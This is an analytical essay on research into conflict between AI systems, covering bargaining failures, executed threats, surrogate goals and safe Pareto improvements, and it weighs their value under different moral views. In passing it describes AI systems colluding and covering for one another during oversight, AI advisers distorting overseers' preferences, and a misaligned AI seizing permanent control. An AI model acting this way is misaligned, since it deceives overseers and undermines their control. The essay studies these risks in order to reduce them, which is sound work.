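# Which AI Conflict Research Is Worth Doing Without Suffering-Focused Premises

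## AI conflict and the suffering-focused case for studying it

AI conflict is a damaging failure to agree between AI systems, or between people who act through them. It includes war, sabotage and executed threats, which are threats carried out because the target did not give in. Much of the research began among people whose main aim is to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. They feared that powerful AI systems bargaining over very large stakes might threaten one another with creating suffering, and might sometimes carry out the threat. The problem is broader than this concern, because AI systems that fight instead of settling can also cause more familiar kinds of harm.

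### Why agents fight when both would gain from a deal

Fighting uses up resources that the parties could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out why rational states may still fail to reach one. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's account to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, and traces such conflicts between rational agents to three main causes.

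One is private information. Suppose two former business partners dispute a sum of 100,000 dollars, and a trial would cost each of them 10,000. If both put the claimant's chance of winning at 55%, the claimant will accept anything above 45,000 and the defendant will pay up to 65,000, so they settle. But each has seen papers the other has not. If the claimant believes the chance is 70% and the defendant believes it is 40%, the claimant wants at least 60,000 and the defendant offers at most 50,000, so they go to court. In general, a deal exists only if (p − q)d is no larger than 2c, where p and q are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, d is the sum in dispute, and c is each side's cost of fighting. The partners could close the gap by showing each other their papers, but each gains from overstating the strength of their case, and an honest disclosure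 may expose a weakness that the other side can use.

Agents may also be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Suppose a hair salon employs a stylist whose following grows every month. The owner and the stylist both earn more if they stay together, and the stylist would gladly promise never to leave and take the clients along. But if no court will enforce that promise, the owner may dismiss the stylist now, while most of the clients still belong to the salon. A rising state likewise cannot bind its stronger future self, so its rival may prefer to attack while the rising state is still weaker. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, standard theories of international relations say that conflict between nations persists mainly because they lack reliable commitment devices.

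The remaining cause of conflict is incompatible demands. Suppose two siblings inherit a house. Each tells a lawyer to accept no less than 60% of its value or go to court, then leaves for a month and can't be reached. Neither wanted a lawsuit, and either would have settled for less had they known of the other's instruction. The ability to commit does not help here, because the conflict comes from two firm commitments, each made without knowing about the other.

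All this assumes that both sides dislike the fight. An agent could also want the other to suffer, or prefer endless punishment to a compromise. Clifton considers the pure forms of these preferences unlikely but warns that weaker forms add to the other causes of conflict. In the lawsuit, a claimant who enjoys watching the defendant pay lawyers has less reason to avoid a trial, so a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a deal. Such preferences might arise if developers select AI agents for doing better than their opponents, since an agent then benefits from a rival's loss even if it loses something itself.

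*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, which Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, describes a further cause of conflict. An agent may misread what the other has done and punish an offence that never happened. His example is the false alarm of a nuclear launch that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced. Clifton also distinguishes these causes by their relation to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intends. Hostile preferences would be a failure of alignment, but the other causes can operate between perfectly aligned systems that each have their own principal, so ordinary safety research may not be enough to prevent conflict.

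### What AI systems may change

A software agent's intentions may be easier to prove than a person's. Clifton describes AGIs that hand over copies of themselves for inspection, so that each side can check what the other has actually committed to. In the lawsuit, the two partners' agents could read each other's files and report only the facts needed for a settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model a version of this idea in which an agent discloses private information only on terms the other side has bound itself to. They prove that, under stated conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. The theorem concerns idealised agents that are transparent to one another. In practice, an agent would first have to establish that the copy it received is genuine, which is an unsolved problem.

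Two AI systems could also delegate to a jointly built successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, which would remove the temptation to break it later. But delegation also makes the siblings' mistake easier to commit. *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

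Speed is the third change, and it mostly makes peace harder to keep. Clifton warns that some systems may have to act in competitive, fast-moving environments with little time to solve problems of cooperation. An agent that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind a rival that does not. AI systems may also be able to start destructive conflicts some time before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. In that case, the early systems would be little better than people at avoiding war. Even much later, an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that no one can establish it without running resource-intensive simulations.

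Clifton notes that a partial improvement in credibility could make matters worse, because an actor whose commitments others believe has more reason to issue threats, and the threats it carries out may do more harm than better treaties prevent. This is the main reason the field needs research on which commitments to encourage, and cannot simply wait for more capable systems to solve the problem.

### Where the research agenda came from

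The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation in London, published Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* in January 2020. Transformative AI is AI that causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This research agenda covers the balance of power among AI developers, credibility, peaceful bargaining, experiments with existing learning systems, the behaviour of human overseers, and the foundations of rational choice.

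The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has always been open about its moral outlook. *S-risks* (2017), the published text of a CLR talk, describes the organisation, then called the Foundational Research Institute, as committed to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating good things. The preface to the agenda, which CLR posted online in December 2019, states the aim as reducing s-risks, which are risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. CLR adopted this wording after a reader objected to an earlier one. The reader pointed out that if humanity settled a vast number of planets and life on each was much like life on Earth today, that future would seem to count as an s-risk under the earlier wording, but the reader was unsure whether it would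 be unacceptably bad.

S-risks could come from malevolence, accident or conflict. CLR considered conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these sources. It was particularly worried that strategic threats "against altruistic values", made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of strategic threats in general.

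CLR also claimed in the preface that its questions were worth answering on a range of moral views. When a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals, the reply was that it changed priorities within AI safety, but that the agenda favoured directions which people without that focus would also value. Rohin Shah, who publishes the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, was not persuaded on the second point. He agreed that the agenda made sense for someone to whom s-risks far outweigh everything else. For anyone else, he expected other technical safety work to do more good, because an AI system that is indifferent to people seemed to him a more likely failure and one that technical work could address more directly. He later told another reader that he did not think the agenda was useless on other views and that it might matter a good deal for strategy. He raises a serious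 objection about opportunity cost, since a research direction can be valuable on every moral view and still be a worse use of an additional researcher's time than the alternatives.

Others came to related questions from different concerns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) set out a research agenda whose stated concern was the survival of humanity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than forty authors, including Clifton. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk still presents work on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems as a means of reducing s-risks.

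### The argument in steps

The case for putting this research first, for someone with CLR's outlook, runs as follows.

1. Some powerful agents, human or artificial, will care about preventing suffering.
2. An adversary who wants something from such an agent can therefore threaten to create suffering.
3. Some targets will refuse, and some adversaries will then carry out the threat.
4. With the technology of the future, the resulting suffering could be cosmically large.
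5. Preventing suffering on that scale should come before other ways of improving the long-term future.

Steps 1 to 4 are mainly empirical, and some are more secure than others. It is hard to doubt that some agents will care about suffering. Given how threats work, others could exploit this concern, as besiegers did when they promised to spare civilians if a city surrendered. The adversary need not be cruel. Even Shah regarded conflict and executed threats as the most plausible route to widespread, deliberate suffering, because an AI system without moral concern has no obvious reason to prefer that people suffer rather than not exist, unless their suffering gives it leverage over someone.

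Whether threats would be carried out depends on why bargaining fails. A threatener may underestimate the target's resolve, or may have committed itself to punishing a target that has committed itself never to yield. How often this would happen between advanced AI systems is unknown. The claim about scale is the most speculative of the four. It requires that AI-equipped actors come to control far more resources than present civilisation does. Many versions also require that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, concedes that there is no direct empirical evidence for s-risks, that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards other ends, and that the worst cases seem much less likely than human extinction. Enormous suffering could also arise without conflict, as a side effect of a civilisation devoting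 a tiny share of its resources to simulations containing sentient beings.

The last step is moral but also includes practical claims. DiGiovanni separates the views it requires: that the welfare of future beings matters greatly and people today can predictably affect it; that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities; and that the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst outcomes rather than improve typical ones. A person could accept the moral claims and still doubt that anyone can now influence such distant events.

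### Suffering-focused and downside-focused views

Suffering-focused views differ in strength. Some allow a good to outweigh an increase in suffering, but only if the good is much greater than the suffering. Stricter views, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of good can compensate for the worst kinds of suffering. These positions are contested, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) devotes a part to critiques, with replies to Gustafsson, Chappell and MacAskill, among others.

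Lukas Gloor, who helped introduce the concept of s-risk, uses a wider category. He calls a value system downside-focused if, given what is known about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Because the label describes what a view recommends in practice, it can apply to people who give suffering no special weight, such as those who care most about inequality, frustrated preferences or violated rights. It can also apply to those who accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. The Asymmetry does not place relieving suffering above the happiness of people who already exist, but when applied to the far future, it too makes preventing miserable lives the main task.

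Upside-focused views, in Gloor's sense, give most weight to securing a very good future. An immense civilisation in which 99% of individuals flourish and 1% suffer greatly meets the definition of an s-risk, yet an upside-focused person may judge it well worth bringing about. Upside-focused and downside-focused views disagree most about extinction. Survival makes it possible to settle space, with whatever happiness and suffering that brings, so Gloor doubts that downside-focused views should favour work to reduce extinction risk. Facts can change which view a person holds. Someone who values happiness and suffering equally will lean towards a downside-focused view if good futures turn out to be fragile and bad ones easy to fall into.

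S-risks therefore still matter even if one rejects the moral step. Almost every view counts severe suffering as bad, and DiGiovanni argues that someone unsure which morality is correct has reason to favour work that so many of them endorse. A rival argument from the same uncertainty is that humanity should first survive so that it can work out what matters. Without the moral step, however, s-risks lose their priority, and research on AI conflict has to compete with work on near-term harm, on extinction or on the loss of a very good future. Clifton accepted in 2021 that preventing catastrophic conflict was "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", but maintained that it could be extremely valuable even to someone who did not care about reducing suffering at all.

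### Five research directions

That claim is too broad to assess for the field as a whole, because the proposals differ in what they would prevent. Five directions cover much of the ground:

- Surrogate goals give an agent an added goal, harmless to its principal if thwarted, so that adversaries aim their threats at that goal instead of at something the principal values.
- Threat-resistant bargaining seeks rules of negotiation under which an agent gains nothing by preparing to harm the other side.
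- Work on commitment races tries to stop agents from hurrying to bind themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible.
- Mechanism design against collusion sets the rules of markets or of oversight so that AI agents do not profit from coordinating at the expense of customers or supervisors.
- Escalation management develops methods for keeping a crisis from growing into a larger conflict than either side wants, including crises in which AI systems advise or act.

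Someone who accepts the suffering-focused argument will value each of these largely by how much it lowers the chance that threats are carried out on a vast scale. For everyone else, the question is which of them are still worth doing without the argument's moral step, and how they then compare.

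## What near-term, extinction-focused and upside-focused grounds count as a loss

Three grounds for studying AI conflict give suffering no special priority. The near-term ground is that AI systems in use now, or within a few years, may harm people, firms or states. The extinction-focused ground is that conflict could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. The upside-focused ground is that conflict could make the future much worse than it might have been, even if humanity survives. People who start from different grounds will often disagree about which research matters, and it helps to separate their disagreements about values from those about facts.

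### A test with three factors

The value of a research direction on a given ground is:

probability of the failure × share of it the research prevents × loss on that ground

The failure is a particular bad event, such as a war between two states' AI systems. Its probability is the chance that it happens if nobody takes special care to prevent it. The share includes only what the research adds, so if capable AI systems or other researchers would have prevented nine out of ten such wars anyway, it includes only the research's effect on the tenth. The loss is how bad the event is by the standard in question, measured, for example, in lives, in money or as a fraction of the value of the future.

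Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war between AI systems kills everyone within a few years, and that a research programme would prevent one in a thousand of these wars. The programme then lowers the chance of such a war by one in ten thousand. On the extinction-focused ground, the war would destroy the entire value of the future, so the programme is worth a ten-thousandth of that value. On the near-term ground, the loss is about eight billion lives, so the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can agree on the chance of war and the share of wars that research would prevent, and differ only on what counts as the loss.

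Only the loss depends directly on values. Someone who cares about people alive today and someone who cares mainly about the far future have no moral reason to disagree about how likely the war is or how much the research would help.

Values do have an indirect effect, because one research direction often bears on several failures. Research on collusion, for example, might stop pricing agents at petrol stations from overcharging motorists, and might also stop AI systems from covering for one another when their overseers inspect them. Each failure has its own probability and preventable share, and the value of the direction is the sum over both failures. Someone worried about extinction will care mostly about AI systems covering for one another, and cannot assume that a method that works on pricing agents will work there too.

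The preventable share can also be negative. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) acknowledge in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that making AI systems better at cooperating may also make them better at colluding against people. A research direction that lowers the chance of war between AI systems could therefore raise the chance of such collusion, and the test has to subtract that harm.

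### Two meanings of "survives"

Almost any research that makes a harmful event less likely has some value on grounds that aren't suffering-focused. Having some value on another ground is therefore a weak test of whether a research direction survives without suffering-focused premises.

It could also mean that the research direction does more good than the best other use of the same effort, such as alignment research. Shah's objection that other technical safety work would do more good relies on this standard. Suppose alignment research addresses a failure with a 10% probability and a total loss, while conflict research addresses one that is equally likely but would destroy 2% of the future's value. Conflict research would then have to prevent more than fifty times as large a share of its risk to be the better choice. It might do so if few people work on conflict and many work on alignment,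 since early researchers may find easy improvements. But this has to be argued for separately from the claim that conflict would be bad.

Clifton and colleagues' claim falls between these two standards. They consider several directions tractable, neglected and important enough to deserve some of the effort that goes into preventing existential catastrophes from AI. They also allow that alignment research may turn out to be the better bet even for reducing conflict, in which case these directions could still deserve some researchers without being the best choice for an additional one.

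The best alternative to conflict research also depends on the ground, so the same research could have stronger alternatives on one ground than on another. For someone concerned with near-term harm, the best alternative might be ordinary computer security or consumer protection. For someone concerned with extinction, it might be alignment or defence against engineered pandemics. An upside-focused person might prefer to work on how governments will divide power and resources once AI has made large parts of space accessible.

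### Near-term harm

On the near-term ground, a loss is any harm that AI systems do to people, firms or states now or in the next few years. The harm need not be permanent or threaten humanity as a whole. If pricing agents overcharge motorists for two years before a regulator stops them, the overcharging counts in full. A war that kills a million people is an enormous loss even if civilisation recovers completely. But a threat that someone carries out in ten thousand years does not count.

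These losses are already large in total. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which followed an international AI safety meeting that May, reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users worldwide. That figure covers all kinds of incidents, so it does not establish how often AI systems harm people by failing to agree with one another or by colluding. Each research direction needs separate evidence on that.

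A person may take the near-term ground because they care most about people who already exist, or because they doubt that anyone can foresee the distant effects of an action. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé develop the second reason in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list. Someone who judges actions by all their consequences must include those in the far future, but often has no non-arbitrary way of telling whether these are good or bad on balance. The paper proposes two ways of setting such consequences aside. One is to leave out every individual for whom it is unclear which option would be best, and decide by the effects on everyone else. The other is to find the largest groups for whom the best option is clear, and decide by what is best for them.

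The main objection is that both methods can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person with such preferences might pay for each exchange and end up where they started with less money. The paper responds that a natural extension of the method to sequences of choices prevents this. It concludes that bracketing favours work on near-term problems over work on the far future.

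Two of the paper's four authors, Clifton and DiGiovanni, also helped build the case for research on AI conflict. Someone persuaded by the paper's argument can agree that a future full of executed threats would be terrible. They doubt the middle factor, because they cannot say whether today's research would make that future more or less likely. More evidence about the research's effects could change their mind, but it would not move someone who gives future people no weight.

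### Extinction and permanent loss of control

On the extinction-focused ground, the loss is total if humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Other harms count only to the extent that they make one of these outcomes more likely. A war that killed a billion people would matter on this ground mainly because it could leave civilisation too weak to survive the next catastrophe.

The best-known version of this outlook is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. An AI system that took over the world would have caused one even if it kept some humans alive, as people conserve giant pandas.

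Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a formula that shows what this rule leaves out. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. With 0 for the situation without an action and 1 for the situation with it, the action changes expected value by:

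(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part, which the paper calls existential impact, is the gain from making survival more likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives. An extinction-focused person counts only the first part, while an upside-focused person counts both.

The paper illustrates the difference with a hypothetical choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the value of the future without the government is 1, the government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The government therefore does more harm than good, even though it is the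 better choice under Maxipok.

Forethought rejects the view that almost every future will be either close to worthless or close to the best possible, which would justify ignoring trajectory impact because survival would be nearly all that matters. One reason is that groups with different values may divide the resources of space among themselves. One group might use its share very well while another wastes its own, which leaves the total value anywhere in between. Groups in a divided future can also threaten one another, so the same assumption that makes threats possible gives a reason to care about more than survival.

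AI conflict can threaten survival directly. *The polarity problem*, an essay on whether one or several AI systems will come to dominate, considers the possibility that humanity becomes a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems, even if many of them are aligned. But the essay also gives reasons to welcome a world with several powerful systems. Humanity may survive if enough of them are aligned, and even if most are not, people may keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

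Research on keeping several AI systems at peace therefore has a clear purpose for someone focused on extinction if several systems exist, but much less of one if a single system gains control early. That person has to include the chance of each kind of world in the first factor.

### The loss of a very good future

For an upside-focused person, humanity can survive, stay in control and still lose most of the value it could have achieved. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill explain how in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of that value. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5% to 10% of the value it could. If that is right, there is far more to gain by improving the future than by making survival certain.

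Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are unlikely to eventually discover what is good and pursue it, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people who learn them will not want to act on them. If there are none, people who begin with different attitudes have little reason to end up with the same ones. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are most worth creating.

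They are more hopeful about trade, even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to care about what is truly good. A rich collector with a tiny part of the world's wealth can acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because he values them more than their owners do. Similarly, a group that wants pleasant human societies might take the Milky Way while a group that wants the greatest total happiness takes all the other galaxies it can reach, and both would get almost everything they want. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by drafting unbreakable contracts and finding bargains that people would miss.

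Trade works less well if both sides always want more resources and want them for different purposes. Two groups that each care only about worshipping their own god, for example, have little to offer each other. How good the future is then depends heavily on what share of resources people with good values control before trading.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have put to good use. Either way, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade makes neither party worse off than if the other did not exist.

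Executed threats are the more obvious danger. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one ever carries out a threat, because they may be less willing than others to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or whether such a system would last.

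How much harm executed threats do depends on the moral view, above all on whether it puts an upper limit on value. On some views, once there are enough good things, adding more makes almost no difference. It then matters whether one subtracts bad things before or after applying the limit. Suppose the limit is 100, and the future contains 10,000 units of good and 500 of bad. If one subtracts first, the net total is 9,500, far above the limit, so the future is as good as it can be. If one applies the limit to the goods first, they count for only 100. The future is then worth 0 if the bads are also limited to 100, and −400 if they have no limit.

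The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on the assumption that executed threats use up a small but meaningful part of future resources.

| Moral view | Will the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads do not weigh much more than goods | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely; the future is worth nothing at best, and probably less than nothing if bads have no comparable limit |
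| Value has no upper limit, and bads do not weigh much more than goods | Uncertain; it depends on whether other groups want compatible uses of the same resources |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, only the views without an upper limit would still give reason for doubt. The two authors conclude that humanity should try hard to prevent them, even at considerable sacrifice, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats. They warn that threats could make some of these futures "worse than extinction".

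The argument shows that a small amount of threatening could do great damage, but not that any threats will occur. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they have not looked into the issue closely. They add that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### How much value executed threats destroy

A simple formula makes the role of values precise. Suppose a share s of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and the rest produces good things. Let each unit of resources spent on good things add 1 unit of value, and let each unit spent on executed threats subtract k. If a future without threats is worth 1, a future with them is worth:

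(1 − s) − ks

The loss is therefore s(1 + k), where s is the good those resources could have produced and ks is the harm they do instead.

If threats take up 1% of resources, the loss is 2% when bads weigh as much as goods (k = 1), 10% when k = 9, and 100% when k = 99. Extinction is a 100% loss at any k, because it leaves neither goods nor bads. So at k = 99, a future in which the other 99% of resources go to good things is worth no more than extinction, and at higher k it is worse.

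Much of the disagreement between upside-focused and suffering-focused people is therefore about the size of k. For someone who accepts k = 1, preventing extinction is fifty times as important as preventing a future in which 1% of resources go to carrying out threats, if the two outcomes are equally likely and equally easy to prevent. At k = 99, preventing one is as important as preventing the other. No finite k is large enough for the strictest suffering-focused views.

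A person can arrive at a high k without giving suffering any moral priority. Harm may take fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of good. Views with an upper limit on value can have a similar effect. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an argument that badness has no matching lower limit, since a solar system full of beings in agony would seem to become many times worse if it held ten times as many of them. Suppose one happy civilisation of a hundred billion people comes close to the upper limit. Someone could in principle fill all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering, so the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. On such a view, even a minuscule chance of the worst future would outweigh everything humanity could gain by surviving. The paper uses this as a reason to doubt views that limit only goodness, but people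 who hold those views have as strong a reason to prevent executed threats as anyone whose ethics are suffering-focused.

The formula leaves out successful extortion. If people with good values hand over a share e of all resources, and the new owners use it for things of no value, the total loss becomes s(1 + k) + e. If they hand over half of all resources and no one carries out a threat, the future loses half its value, whatever k is. This affects the choice of research, because a method could make executed threats harmless without stopping people from handing resources to extortioners. An upside-focused person with a low k may care more about preventing these transfers than about preventing harm from executed threats.

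### Whether conflict research would change the outcome

A large loss gives no reason to fund research that would not prevent it. Clifton and colleagues set out two conditions that must both hold for technical work on conflict to make a difference. The first is that AGIs will not always avoid conflict by themselves, which holds if some of them do not mind fighting or if they become able to fight before they can settle their disputes. The second is that alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. If it were both sufficient and necessary, separate research on conflict would be redundant.

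They restrict the question to conflict that no human principal would endorse after reflection. If two governments knowingly order their AI systems to fight, the problem lies in human motives, and better AI design will not solve it. They also assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from AI conflict are high enough to matter. They remark that the case for this work seems stronger for people who prioritise s-risks.

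The second condition helps to explain that remark. Alignment is insufficient if aligned systems can still end up at war unintentionally, which everyone has a reason to prevent. It is also unnecessary if developers can make even a misaligned system less inclined to fight. For example, they could stop rewarding agents for beating their rivals, which might keep the agents from becoming hostile, whatever other goals they develop.

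But if a misaligned system then takes permanent control, everything is already lost from an extinction-focused person's point of view, and how the system later treats its rivals doesn't add to the loss. The benefit Clifton and colleagues have in mind is a lower chance of outcomes worse than extinction. That matters a great deal to a suffering-focused person, but it matters to an upside-focused person only to the extent that the future can have negative value. On extinction-focused grounds, the case for this research has to rest mainly on conflicts that could occur before humanity loses control.

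A more general objection is that capable AI systems will avoid conflict without help. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with different goals usually come to benefit from one another, keep out of each other's way or ignore each other. This is some reason to expect peace most of the time, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures, which are what matter if a single war could be catastrophic. Animals that avoid fighting are also poor evidence about systems whose relative strength may change within months.

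Another version of the objection is that a rational agent can protect itself from threats by never giving in, since nobody gains from threatening an agent known to refuse. According to a reply posted with the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, this can fail because the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it still expected the target to behave differently. By the time it learns of the refusal, it may be unable to withdraw the threat.

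A third version relies on alignment. An aligned system should ask its overseers before starting a war, and a very capable one could help them find a better way to bargain. Researchers could then leave the whole problem to later AI systems. Clifton and colleagues agree in part, and advise against spending much time now on questions that AI assistants will be able to answer later. But they argue that some decisions will come too early for such help and may be impossible to undo. Developers might settle on systems that cannot prove their intentions to others. AI advisers might unintentionally distort their overseers' preferences, leading them to approve a conflict they would once have rejected. A catastrophe might also leave no overseer able to correct a mistake.

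For this reason, Clifton does not think researchers must solve bargaining before advanced AI arrives. It may be enough for the first aligned systems and their overseers to start from reasonable ideas and avoid irreversible commitments, so that they can correct their other mistakes later. One proposed product of the research is a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their systems.

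DiGiovanni makes a similar argument in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. He expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. But he does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early systems or the people in charge of them may rule it out by accident. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system ever to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed every human, nobody could approve the adoption of a surrogate goal, and the system would remain exposed to threats it could have deflected. Whether this exposure counts as a loss depends on the ground, since an extinction-focused person would regard everything after the war as irrelevant.

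The reply about early decisions is plausible, but it makes the research less valuable than it first appears. Suppose that capable systems would avoid 90% of conflicts unaided, and that research would prevent 1% of the remainder. Research would then prevent 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand, of all the conflicts. If capable systems would avoid 99%, that share falls to one in ten thousand. No one has good estimates of these numbers. Someone with k = 1 has much more reason to look for a better use of the same effort than someone with a very high k, who may find the research worthwhile even at the lower figure.

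The objection has little force on the near-term ground, because today's systems can do their harm before more capable ones arrive to prevent it. A comparable doubt on this ground is that firms may fix the problem for commercial reasons. A company has a strong incentive to repair a purchasing agent that negotiates badly for it, but no such incentive to repair a pricing agent that has learned to keep prices high together with its competitors' agents, because the company profits at its customers' expense.

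## Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals draw threats away from a principal's real interests. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post a year later. The idea remained theoretical for almost a decade.

### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

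*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a simple example. Bob runs a business and lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice wants him out of the local market, so she threatens to spend $100 on adverts against his business unless he withdraws. If Bob gives in, he loses the market. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the adverts damage his business and Alice has wasted $100.

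Bob could instead tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead, and she loses nothing by switching because she is just as likely to get what she wants. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

This works only if the agent is as ready to give in to the new threat as to the old one. If it takes the threat to burn money less seriously, Alice will go back to threatening adverts. If it takes that threat more seriously, Bob will lose the market more often than he would have without the surrogate goal.

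Alice must also believe that the agent has the goal. She can't tell from the outside whether the agent really cares about burnt money or its owner just claims it does, and she has no reason to threaten to burn money if she suspects nobody cares about it.

Finally, the two threats must cost Alice the same to carry out. If burning money cost more, she would stay with the adverts. If it cost much less, she could make threats that she would previously have thought too expensive.

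When all three conditions hold exactly, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat, so she might still choose the adverts. To discourage this, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts. But an adversary who has never heard of surrogate goals will threaten adverts anyway, and will then face an agent that doesn't bargain as Bob intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes another solution, which is to give Alice a small discount. Bob's agent might treat burning $95 as seriously as spending $100 on adverts. Alice then saves $5 whenever she carries out a threat, which also compensates her for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about the burned money.

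Bob could instead pay Alice to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how likely she was to threaten him and how much she would accept. He could also commit his agent never to give in, but unlike a surrogate goal, that would leave Alice worse off and give her a reason to resist the arrangement.

### Safe Pareto improvements and renegotiation

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Because an SPI leaves nobody worse off however the parties would otherwise have bargained, nobody has to predict how the negotiation would have gone. In the general form that the Center on Long-Term Risk uses, let p be the list of strategies the parties might follow, P the set of all such lists under consideration, and uᵢ(p) the payoff to party i. A change f to the strategies is an SPI if, for every party i and every p in P:

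uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their model, people send delegates to play a game and cannot put probabilities on what the delegates will do. The people can still rewrite the delegates' instructions so that everyone is at least as well off, provided the delegates behave consistently. For example, the delegates must play two games the same way if only the names of the options differ. The game with adverts and the game with burnt money have the same structure for Alice and Bob's agent, so the agent should give in equally often in both.

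DiGiovanni gives two reasons to prefer SPIs to other ways of preventing conflict. First, the parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be, which may be what they are fighting over. Second, each party makes the same demands as before, so an SPI by itself doesn't make their demands more likely to clash or make anyone easier to exploit.

Renegotiation is an SPI that two parties adopt together. Each side follows its original strategy, but if bargaining fails, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other side has proposed the same one. If the other side's strategy doesn't include this step, nothing changes.

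In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. A demands that half of the successor's values be its own. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then proposes that both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices. They do this because both prefer a struggle they might win to certain destruction.

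The parties could go further and simulate the war, then honour the result as if they had fought it. A stronger party has less reason to object to this than to a coin toss, because it would probably win the simulation too. DiGiovanni mentions two human precedents but warns that they differ from the AI case in important ways. Armies sometimes let a pair of champions decide a battle, and warriors of the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy and getting away, which was called counting coup.

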